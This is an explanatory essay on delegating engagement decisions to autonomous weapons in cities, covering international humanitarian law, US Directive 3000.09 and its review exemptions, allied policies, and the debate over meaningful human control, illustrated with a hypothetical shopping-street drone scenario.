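# Delegating engagement decisions to autonomous weapons in cities: rules of engagement, human control and speed

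## What is being delegated, and why cities make it harder

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons for a long time. Examples include ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles and, in a crude way, landmines. With an ordinary weapon, a soldier or officer makes the engagement decision, which is the decision to use force against a particular target at a particular time. With an autonomous weapon, a commander settles part of that decision in advance and leaves the rest to sensors and software.

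How much a commander may leave to autonomous weapons depends on military policy, the weapon's engineering and international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. It also depends heavily on the place, since a weapon that is fairly easy to justify on the open sea can be very hard to justify in a street.

### The steps of an attack

An attack on a target that moves or appears without warning goes through roughly six steps. The attacker has to find the target, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack, strike, and assess the result. (American targeting doctrine has nearly the same list: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.)

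Machines can carry out many of the steps in an attack. A camera, radar or microphone detects an object that stands out from its background. Software then compares the object with a target profile, a stored description of what the weapon may attack, such as the shape, heat signature and speed of one type of tank. Guided missiles have been able to track a moving object, keeping it in the sensor's field, for decades. Guidance systems also carry out most of the strike. Machines are less able to assess the result. A camera can show that a vehicle is burning, but it gives little information about the people in the flat behind it.

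The decision step is different in kind. Software can apply a rule such as "if the match with the profile is good enough and the object is inside the permitted area, fire," but this only compares measurements. Whether the strike is lawful and worth the harm it would cause depends on facts that no profile contains, such as whether the building next door is empty tonight.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, defines the category by two of these functions, selecting the target and applying force to it. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* counts a weapon as autonomous if sensor readings and a generalized target profile trigger the strike with no human intervention after activation. Navigating by itself or locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not make a weapon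 autonomous, and a weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The paper's examples include mines, some loitering munitions (armed drones that circle until they find a target), close-in guns that shoot down missiles, and active protection systems, which destroy rockets just before they hit a tank.

Some lawyers dislike describing this as handing a decision to a machine. A 2018 guest post on an ICRC blog, which does not state the organisation's policy, argues that the software is itself a means of human control. On this account, the choice is between a decision that a person makes during the attack and a decision process that people wrote earlier and a computer executes. In the second case people still make a decision, but it is broader, more like setting a policy than picking a target.

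The ICRC agrees that the decision to attack always belongs to a person. Users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the particular object that will trigger a strike, and probably will not know it beforehand. The ICRC concludes that they must judge in advance every strike that could happen anywhere in the area while the weapon is active. In its view, each of those attacks legally begins at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. A commander therefore makes one judgement in advance and delegates to the weapon the task of applying it to circumstances that nobody has seen yet. The wider the area and the longer the period, the more that judgement has to cover.

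### One street, three arrangements

Suppose a company of soldiers holds one end of a shopping street. An enemy armoured troop carrier has stopped halfway along it, outside a pharmacy with five floors of flats above. A small armed drone circles overhead, and its software has matched the carrier to a target profile.

In the first arrangement, the drone cannot strike until its operator approves. Engineers and soldiers call this having a human in the loop. The operator sees on the picture that two people are going into the pharmacy, waits until they have left and walked away, and then presses the button. Because a person has selected this target, the weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous.

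With one setting changed, the software announces that it will attack the carrier in ten seconds unless the operator cancels. When the same two people go into the pharmacy, the operator has to notice them, work out what their presence means for the attack and press the button before the count runs out, or the drone strikes. The human is now on the loop, and the drone is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

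In the third arrangement, nobody is watching. An officer loaded the carrier's profile, confined the drone to this street for forty minutes and launched it while the street was empty. Half an hour later, the carrier and the pharmacy's customers arrive. The human is out of the loop, so any protection those customers have comes from the limits the officer set at launch and anything the designers built in.

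Much can blur these arrangements in practice. An operator with a button to press may approve everything, and a supervisor with a veto may be very alert. Radio matters too. If the link to the drone fails, the drone that needs approval holds its fire. The drone that needs only the absence of a veto goes on to attack, unless its designers made it abort when the link drops. A weapon can thus pass from supervised to unsupervised without anyone having ordered it. (American policy has its own definitions of these categories, which do not depend on the loop vocabulary.)

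### The orders and the law

The officer in the street is bound by both the law and rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders from political and military authorities that state when, where, against what and on whose authority troops may use force. ROE can be much tighter than the law. For instance, a commander might forbid any explosive weapon in the shopping street without a colonel's approval, even against a lawful target. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Urban Operations* (2013), the American manual for urban operations involving more than one service, most urban battles since 1967 were fought under at least one restriction on losses among the force's own troops, harm to civilians and their property, or the use of certain weapons.

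The law applies whatever the orders say. Its main duties in an attack are distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. The troop carrier is a military objective by nature, wherever it stands. A hotel is not one by nature, but it can become one through its use. The ICRC gives the example of a hotel that temporarily houses troops, which stops being a military objective when that use ends. A target profile that describes the hotel's walls and windows will match the building just as well after the troops leave.

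Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. In the shopping street, the advantage of destroying the carrier may stay the same all day while the expected harm changes by the hour as the flats fill and empty. The attacker must also count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm. If the blast would break a water main supplying a hospital, the estimate must include the harm to patients.

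Precautions are the practical steps that an attacker must take, where feasible, to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. This last duty matters when people walk into the pharmacy during the countdown, because someone has to notice them and be able to stop the drone. The ICRC adds that an attacker cannot excuse omitting a precaution by saying that the chosen weapon was too fast to allow it. If another weapon would have let a person intervene, and using it was feasible, the law may require the attacker to use that weapon.

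### What a city changes

The U.S. joint manual and the U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Urban Operations* (2022) both describe a city as an "urban triad" of man-made terrain, population and infrastructure, all dense and entangled with one another. Both manuals address commanders of human troops rather than users of autonomous weapons, so what follows about sensors and software is partly inference. But the difficulties are physical and remain when software takes over from a soldier.

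The most obvious difficulty in cities is that fighters and civilians share the same small space. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a very small area can hold both a large enemy force and a large number of neutral people. Their manual compares operations in cities, deserts, jungles and mountains, and jungles are the most similar to cities. In both, soldiers see and shoot at short range and radios work badly, but jungles have few civilians. In a city, poor information puts many people at risk of being killed by mistake.

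Sight lines in a city are often only a few metres long, which gives an attacker less time to observe a target. A hypothetical vehicle moving at 10 metres a second would stay in sight for five minutes on open ground with a clear view of 3 kilometres, but for only three seconds while crossing a 30-metre gap between two buildings. A faster processor helps with target matching, but it does not lengthen the view or reveal a school bus about to turn out of a side street.

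Cities also have height and depth. A ten-storey building may occupy no more of a map than a small field, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff reckon that it offers eleven times the defensible space, counting its ten floors and roof but not its cellars. People can move between those floors, and between the cellars and the sewers or subway tunnels, without being seen from overhead. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps tell commanders to consider this unseen internal space as well as the streets. If an officer limits an autonomous drone's strikes to a box on a map, that box will include floors of rooms the officer knows almost nothing about. Counting the people on the pavement gives little indication of how many are inside.

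Buildings and networks also change their use. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps warn that enemy forces can use a city's infrastructure to fight and to supply themselves. They also recommend that their own forces put command posts in existing buildings and use commercial communications and civilian telephone wiring. Armies in towns routinely use civilian buildings, so a building with both civilian and military uses need not be the result of trickery. A sensor that measures shape and heat has trouble detecting military use because it often leaves no mark on the outside of a building. Vehicles are hardly easier to classify. The ICRC describes a weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and points out that similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could trigger it.

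Radio and satellite signals are also less dependable in cities. Walls, street layouts and weak batteries in portable sets degrade the FM radio that smaller units rely on, and the U.S. Army and Marine Corps tell forces to prepare for disrupted satellite services. Tall buildings block and reflect the signals that navigation receivers need. Remedies such as relay stations, which drones can carry, add more equipment that can fail. If the link is lost in the street scene, the supervisor can no longer see what is happening or stop the attack.

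A correct decision to fire can still end badly, because munitions behave differently between buildings. Wind in the gaps between tall blocks can push some of them off course. According to the same manual, urban terrain can cause up to 25 percent of rounds to miss their intended point of impact, and a miss in a city is more likely to hit people or buildings than a miss in a desert.

A battle for a city lasts weeks but consists of encounters that last seconds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress how slow urban fighting is: at Hue in 1968, US Marines needed three weeks to clear seven blocks, house by house. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps write that urban combat compresses "the time available to think and act" at the tactical level. The slow pace is useful because, as the Joint Chiefs also note, troops need patience and long observation to learn what is normal in a neighbourhood before they can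 spot what is not. A force that has watched the shopping street for a fortnight knows when the pharmacy is busy, but the weapon can use that knowledge only if somebody has turned it into a limit that the software can apply.

### A restraint that is loosening

Until now, armed forces have mostly kept autonomous weapons out of cities. The ICRC reports that they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, and that most of these weapons operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The harm they did to civilians led states to restrict them, and most states later banned anti-personnel mines.

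This record is weaker support for urban use than it may look. A ship's gun that has performed well against missiles for years has done so against fast metal objects over water, with hardly anyone nearby, so a commander can learn little from its record about a drone that searches for trucks in a town. Even familiar defensive systems raise new questions when they move. A tank with an active protection system can drive down a street, and a rocket that travels 200 metres a second crosses a 100-metre street in half a second. The rocket is easy to distinguish from civilian objects, but no crew member can check for pedestrians in that time, so the only useful human choice is whether to switch the system on before entering the street.

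The ICRC sees the old limits weakening, and points to swarms, artificial intelligence in targeting, and offensive loitering munitions that broaden both the kinds of target and the situations of use. Stop Killer Robots' campaign paper *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says autonomous weapons are now reaching the battlefield in Ukraine. This is difficult to check, because a video of a drone strike does not show whether a person approved it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) makes the same reservation about public information in general. The direction seems clear enough, but it is not publicly known how often unsupervised weapons have actually attacked in populated areas. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the states that met in Geneva in November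 2026 gave themselves two more years to work on an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

### Software that only recommends

Much of the public argument about machines and targeting concerns decision-support software rather than autonomous weapons. This software sorts intelligence and proposes targets, and people then decide whether to attack and carry out the strike by other means. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used two such tools in Gaza, Lavender and The Gospel, to generate lists of people and to select military objectives. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report, warns against confusing these tools with weapons that attack without human intervention. The ICRC also excludes decision-support software from its definition of autonomous weapons and treats it separately.

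The distinction is sound, but a wrongful strike that began with a recommendation can still be evidence about autonomous weapons, even though it is not an example of one going wrong. Both kinds of system have to identify targets, and a profile that rests on old or biased data will pick out the wrong people or things in either. Both are also vulnerable to what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Prompt Media mentions the risk that operators come to approve the software's proposals automatically. If people who must approve each target let errors through, there is reason to worry that a supervisor who has ten seconds and only a veto will too.

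Evidence about tools that recommend targets applies only partly to autonomous drones. A targeting tool may work from telephone records and lists of names, while a drone works from heat and shape, so the tool's error rate cannot be used to estimate the drone's. An analyst with hundreds of proposals to review may also check each one less carefully than a supervisor who watches a single drone over a single street. The evidence is most relevant to the human's role and least relevant to how often a sensor will mistake one truck for another.

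### Speed and review

Speed is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy, but its effect varies between the steps of an attack. If software finds and identifies the carrier a minute before a human lookout would have, whoever reviews the attack has an extra minute to do so, unless the software also strikes at once. The result depends on how the commander uses that time, and the temptation is to use it to shoot first.

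A weapon's speed may not matter much in the desert, where the target stays in view for a long time and there are few people to look for. In a city street, the reviewer has more to check, including the pavement, the flats and the current use of a hotel, and may have a clear view for only three seconds. If the weapon acts within those three seconds, a person cannot approve each strike, and the power to veto one becomes a formality. The weapon's speed therefore shortens review where there is most to check. A force need not use all of that speed. It may lose little by waiting for a person to look before it strikes a parked carrier, but if the carrier is about to fire on a patrol, waiting can also lead to deaths.

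## What military policy requires a human to decide

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09, lets American armed forces use weapons that attack without a person approving each strike. But it requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", although it defines "operator", "failure" and "operating state".

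The requirement covers commanders as well as operators, so the judgement an officer uses before the drone takes off, in choosing the street, the forty minutes and the target profile, may be enough to satisfy it. The directive doesn't rule out any of the three arrangements in the shopping street. The department sorts weapons into classes and sends some of them to senior officials, who decide case by case whether the human role is large enough. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular weapon may be used in a particular city has to classify the weapon, check for an exemption, and then find out exactly what the officials approved.

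### Picking a target or picking a type of target

Directive 3000.09 applies to lethal and non-lethal weapons, from design through testing to use. It excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, and mines. Mines therefore need no review under the directive, even though they are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, probably including targeting software that only gives advice.

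For everything else, the classification depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. If an operator sees four enemy tanks parked behind a warehouse and sends a drone to attack those four, the drone may choose which to hit first and still count as semi-autonomous, because a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group. If the operator instead tells the drone to attack any tank of that model in the district, the drone is autonomous, because the Department of Defense excludes a general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, from the meaning of "specific target group".

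A weapon ordered to attack a particular model of tank is autonomous even if the district contains only one tank of that model, because no person has selected that specific tank. A person who selects specific targets at least has a chance to notice that one of them, such as a warehouse, stands next to a clinic.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may detect, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, and determine when to fire. A person must select the target but need not set the time of the attack. In the shopping street, the operator could select the troop carrier at noon and let the drone's software determine when to strike. The semi-autonomous classification doesn't require anyone to check the pharmacy door again before the strike, although the law and the general duty of human judgement may well require it.

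Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on and searches a patch of ground. The department treats these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are inside that patch. In a desert, a crew can often manage this by watching the target and firing promptly, but in a town another vehicle may drive into the patch while the missile is in the air. Because the definition refers to tactics rather than to the missile alone, it seems the same missile could be clearly semi-autonomous in open country and doubtfully so in a street.

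An operator-supervised weapon, such as the drone with the ten-second countdown, must be designed to let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon malfunctions. The department sets no minimum number of seconds, so a reviewer has to judge whether a trained person could notice the two customers and cancel the attack in the time the design allows.

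### Stopping when the plan no longer fits

A weapon of any class must complete its engagements within the period and area that the commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The drone that the officer launched for forty minutes may not strike after that without further operator input. If its radio link has failed by then, it can't receive that input and must end the engagement.

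Time and place are easy to turn into limits that a machine can follow, but other intentions are harder. The officer launched the drone while the street was empty and probably meant it to strike only while the street stayed empty. A drone with a clock and a satellite receiver can stay within its time and area limits and still strike after the customers arrive, because nothing on board counts pedestrians. A reviewer could reasonably object that such a drone doesn't meet the requirement in a city. But somebody has to state the condition first, because testers will check only the area and time if the paperwork lists nothing else.

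The Department of Defense also requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, screens that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These measures must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that this doesn't mean minimizing risk by never engaging a target. Unintended engagements include collateral damage beyond what the law, the ROE and the commander's intent allow, so a drone that hits the right carrier but kills more people in the flats than these allow has made an unintended engagement. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable rate.

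### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon with no exemption needs two approvals, each requiring three officials to agree. The first comes before formal development, which begins roughly when engineers stop maturing the technology and start building the product. The second comes before fielding, when the weapon is made available for operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
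|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design includes what people need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
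| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed performance under realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Risk to people and objects other than targets | The design and the concept for its use account for it | No separate item |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Despite the blank in the fourth row, officials must still check before fielding that operators can use the weapon in accordance with the law of war, including distinction and proportionality. But the only item that deals directly with bystanders comes when the weapon may exist only as drawings and prototypes. Officials then have to judge the danger from a plan for its use, and the weapon may end up somewhere very different from the place the plan describes.

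Before fielding, they must also confirm that someone will monitor for changes in the operational environment, the data and the use of the weapon that could lead to failures. A force that monitors these changes properly would notice that operations were moving from farmland to suburbs before the weapon got there.

### What escapes senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review if they are not intended to work autonomously in any mode. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming it, are also exempt. The other exemptions concern defence and are the most likely to matter in a city.

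An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is exempt when it defends an occupied installation or vehicle against attacks that are time-critical or numerous enough to overwhelm the defenders. To qualify, it must also select and engage only materiel targets, such as rockets, missiles and drones, rather than people. A tank's active protection system fits if the crew can switch it off, because it protects the people inside and shoots only at rockets, which leave no time to deliberate. If engineers altered the system to fire at the soldier holding the launcher, it would lose the exemption.

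The exemption applies regardless of location, so a tank that qualifies on a training range also qualifies in a shopping street, where fragments from an intercepted rocket could hit pedestrians. The exemption removes only the senior review. The crew and their commanders must still obey the law and the ROE, and the weapon must still pass its tests and allow appropriate human judgement.

The Department of Defense has a looser exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. These weapons too may engage only materiel, but the attack doesn't have to be time-critical or massive. Read literally, the exemption could cover a supervised gun that protects a robot supply truck by firing at enemy vehicles along its route. This seems odd, since an uncrewed truck is usually worth less than a crewed one, and waiting for a person to decide does less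 harm when no friendly lives are at stake. The exemption matters in a city because a civilian vehicle is much easier to mistake for an enemy vehicle than for a rocket.

In cases of urgent military need, the department can also skip the reviews altogether. Any of the officials responsible for them may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the approval requirement and the section on reviews. The duty to allow human judgement and the separate section on testing still apply. A weapon covered by a waiver must therefore formally meet the same standard as any other, but those officials no longer check whether it does.

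*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and give the waiver's expected duration, and it may have a classified annex. This helps oversight, but the military could use a weapon under a waiver in a city for most of a month before Congress is notified.

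### From open terrain to a city

Suppose senior officials approved a loitering drone to attack armoured vehicles on open terrain without a person approving each attack. A combatant commander, the officer in charge of American forces in a region, now wants to use it in a city. Does the drone need a new senior review?

The drone almost certainly needs a new review before it is used in a city if its approval covered only open terrain. The department requires one for a modified version of an approved weapon when its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the scope of the earlier approval. A city differs from open terrain in nearly every respect that matters to this drone, including sight lines and radio reception. None of the exemptions applies, because the drone hunts for vehicles rather than defending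 anyone.

The Department of Defense separately requires combatant commanders to use each weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing, training and approval. The commander's lawyer might argue that the rule on modified versions and variants doesn't apply, since the drone and its software are unchanged, but using the drone in the city would still be outside its approval. Engineers would probably have to change the software anyway, because a profile that works against a plain background is unlikely to work unaltered among parked lorries and shop awnings.

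Whether the drone needs a new approval could depend on the wording of the original one. If the officials approved attacks on armoured vehicles "in land operations", the commander can argue that the approval already covers cities. A careful reviewer would then check what evidence the officials had. If every test took place on a range, the broad wording is a poor reason to think that they considered apartment blocks. The department also requires monitoring for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, so the drone may need urban tests even if it needs no new approval.

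Some places are hard to classify, such as a farming village, a suburb that most residents have left, or a motorway through an industrial estate. The directive sets no threshold of population density, so somebody must decide whether the new setting differs substantially from the approved one. An internal working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked. The list of those who may ask includes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, but not the regional commander who wants the drone. The department requires written records of decisions that a weapon is exempt, but the directive doesn't require them for decisions that an old approval covers a new place, although that is the easiest way to avoid a second review.

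The commander could ask to have an operator select each vehicle instead. This would reduce the danger, but it might not avoid the review. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode intended for autonomous operation, and this drone has such a mode. The department's flow chart is more lenient, since its only test is whether the weapon is intended for semi-autonomous use. Disabling the autonomous mode before the drone enters the city would satisfy both versions of the exemption. It would also protect against an operator switching modes by mistake or under pressure.

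### Is "appropriate" enough?

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, has criticised the directive since its first version in 2012. It objects that the policy sets up a procedure rather than a limit. Officials can approve an autonomous weapon or waive the review, and a later administration can rewrite the policy. The directive also does not bind American agencies outside the Defense Department.

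Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update to its directive on autonomous weapons, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements. According to Breaking Defense (2023), he also called the update "not a major policy change". An analysis in Lawfare also concluded that the substance had changed little, but described the clearer account of which weapons need extra scrutiny as an improvement.

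In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the American delegation defended US policy by arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon. It said the right level depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon, since a computer may do some things better than a person.

This is a good argument against requiring approval for every shot. Requiring a sailor to approve each interception of an incoming missile could get the ship sunk without protecting a single civilian. But if the right level depends on context, a policy should give some idea of which facts raise or lower it, and the directive gives little guidance on this. Its review criteria mention risks to "non-targets" but not cities, crowds or civilians by name. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether forty unsupervised minutes are appropriate for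 the drone in the shopping street, and the text would not settle it. Human Rights Watch is right about the missing limit, but the reviews are more than a formality, because they require someone senior to sign off on a particular weapon for a particular use.

### British, NATO and Australian policy

America's allies use similar terms, which The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, compares. The November 2024 version of the British military's rules on AI calls for "appropriate human oversight". A broader British policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, seeks meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under that policy, a human may supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits beforehand. The officer who confines a drone to one street for forty minutes might therefore satisfy the policy, if the limits are tight enough for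 that street.

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The wording is nearly identical to one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Because it covers every kind of military AI, it gives even less guidance on a particular attack than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which at least refers to the use of force.

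Australia seems to have committed to less. The Cove describes its position in the United Nations talks as permissive and in line with its partners in AUKUS, the security pact with Britain and the United States. The Cove also reports that 42 states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025, which Australia did not join. In the UN talks, Australia has described a system of control in which legal reviews, testing, training and orders each restrain a weapon at a different stage. The idea is sensible, but it gives commanders no rule for how much one stage may make up for another.

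"Oversight" sounds weaker than "judgement", since a person can oversee a machine by watching it, and "control" sounds stronger than either. In practice the differences may be small, because each policy qualifies its main word with "appropriate" or leaves the detail to context. If British, American and Australian troops were operating together in the shopping street, each force could cite its own policy for or against using the countdown drone. If the coalition wanted one answer, it would have to write it into its ROE.

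### Limits from the companies that supply AI

Some limits have come from suppliers instead of governments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 had already directed officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. President Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed agencies to prevent companies from disabling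 or restricting AI systems on which troops depend. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Anthropic's condition would have been stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons after review. However, a contract can restrict only one company's software, and a government with several suppliers can use another's.

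### A directive under revision

The 2023 text may not last much longer. The same memorandum, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the secretary 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it could have revised the policy without announcing it, as it did with its targeting manual in April.

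The memorandum says little about the human role in the new version. The White House wants AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition fits a supervisor who can veto attacks better than a person who must approve each one, and corrective action is of limited use after a warhead has exploded. The memorandum doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the order leaves the drafting to the Pentagon, which may keep the phrase.

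The new targeting manual, which Bloomberg News reviewed in a report carried by NDTV (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*), is more explicit. It says that humans currently initiate actions, and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The manual notes serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That assurance is stricter than Directive 3000.09. Both the assurance and the manual could be accurate, since the official described present practice and the manual also covers future systems, but a commander could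 not rely on a press statement as a rule for future operations.

Much of the debate about the update concerns definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 24 July 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than starting again. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande go further in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. They point out that officials tend to apply the directive to the drone or munition, while the software that coordinates many drones may soon choose the targets. They would count such software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

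Suppose a program collects video from twenty drones over a city, picks out a vehicle and sends a munition to its coordinates. On its own, the munition looks semi-autonomous because it only goes where it is sent. But the directive defines an operator as a person, and no person has selected the vehicle. A reviewer who looks at the program and the munition together should already classify the arrangement as autonomous. Different offices reviewing them separately could miss this, and the CSIS proposal would help prevent that. Bondar and Mande also say, less carefully, that the directive would cover any software whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include tools that only recommend targets, which their own definition excludes as long as a person makes the selection.

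Congress may write some of these requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate draft with rules on autonomous weapons and a less detailed House version that would require the Pentagon to update the directive. In mid-2026, neither had a clear path to becoming law.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September 2026, to field these weapons faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 2027. Its leaders are seeking acquisition powers like those of a military service. The 2023 directive requires the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit their autonomous weapons for senior review. If the new command starts developing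 its own weapons, the revised directive will have to require the same of it.

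## The dispute over meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call for "meaningful human control", a rival standard to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce the harm weapons do to civilians, proposed the phrase in a 2013 paper on British policy. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted to know how much control that meant. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack.

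The argument began with two claims that few people reject: a machine should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses a fire button each time a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation, does not have real control. "Meaningful" stood for whatever that person lacks. Richard Moyes of Article 36 later accepted that other adjectives might serve, but he preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because it states a general principle instead of leaving everything to context.

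### What a person in control needs

In its early papers, Article 36 called for the people who plan and launch an attack to know enough about the target area, start the attack by a deliberate act and be accountable for the result. In a fuller version in 2016, Moyes added that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people must be able to intervene in time. Later writers have often rearranged these demands, but four conditions recur.

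The person must understand the weapon, including what sets it off and how it fails. The officer who launches the drone in the shopping street, for instance, should know whether a lorry with pipes on its roof can match the profile of an armoured carrier. The person must also know the setting, including the pharmacy and the flats as well as the carrier, and have enough time to consider both the weapon and the setting before deciding. Finally, the person must be able to stop the attack, which requires a working radio link and the authority to use it.

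Much of the dispute is about whether one person must meet all four conditions at the moment of the attack. The officer at launch has time and perhaps a fortnight's knowledge of the street, but may be unable to stop a strike half an hour later. The supervisor with the ten-second countdown can stop the strike but has very little time to decide. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* summarises a talk by Marcel Dickow, who wanted the operator to understand the situation first, including the state of the weapon, and then have the option to act. He also distinguished control by design, such as a usable screen, from control in use, meaning the procedures people follow.

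Requiring that a human always be able to stop an attack would rule out weapons that armies have used for centuries, such as artillery, because nobody can call back a shell. In a 2015 primer, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that people must make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have training and a properly tested weapon. They did not require that anyone be able to stop the attack once it is under way.

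The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) instead proposed two tests, tracking and tracing. A weapon passes the tracking test if its behaviour responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design or use it and to the relevant facts around it. It passes the tracing test if at least one person involved in its design or use understood both what it could do and their own responsibility for it. The unsupervised drone would fail the tracking test because nothing on board reacts when the customers arrive.

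In a session that the United Nations transcribed, Australia's delegate called "meaningful human control" vague and "subject to differing interpretations", and accepted "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a pragmatic compromise. The complaint has some force because so many versions of the phrase are in circulation, but the replacement is hardly more precise, and it takes a specific case to show what either phrase would forbid.

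### Three seconds on an avenue

A parked carrier is too easy a case, because the attacker can usually wait. Suppose a patrol vehicle is driving along an avenue lined with open shops with flats above them. From a third-floor window 600 metres ahead, a gunner fires an anti-tank missile that flies at about 200 metres a second, so it will arrive in three seconds. A computer-controlled turret on the vehicle's roof detects the launch and can shoot at the missile or at the window. Shooting at the window could also protect the vehicle, because many anti-tank missiles hit only if the gunner keeps his sight on the target until impact, and incoming bullets may spoil his aim. The bullets take about a second to reach the window, which leaves two seconds to decide.

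If a person must approve each attack, the turret may do neither on its own. A serious moral argument for this rule is that nobody should die because a sensor reading matched a profile, without another person having decided on it. The practical argument is that a person can notice something the programmers left out, and afterwards everyone knows who decided. On the avenue, the rule works fairly well for the window. A crew member may be able to press a button within two seconds, but he can't find out who else lives in the flat, so an honest operator would mostly decline and rely on armour, smoke and luck.

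The same rule works poorly for the missile. The missile is not a civilian, and if it hits the vehicle, the explosion may well hurt more pedestrians than fragments from an interception would. Campaigners don't generally insist on the rule in this form. Human Rights Watch (2025) agreed that "absolute human control is not required" but complained that nobody had clearly defined "direct" and "indirect" control.

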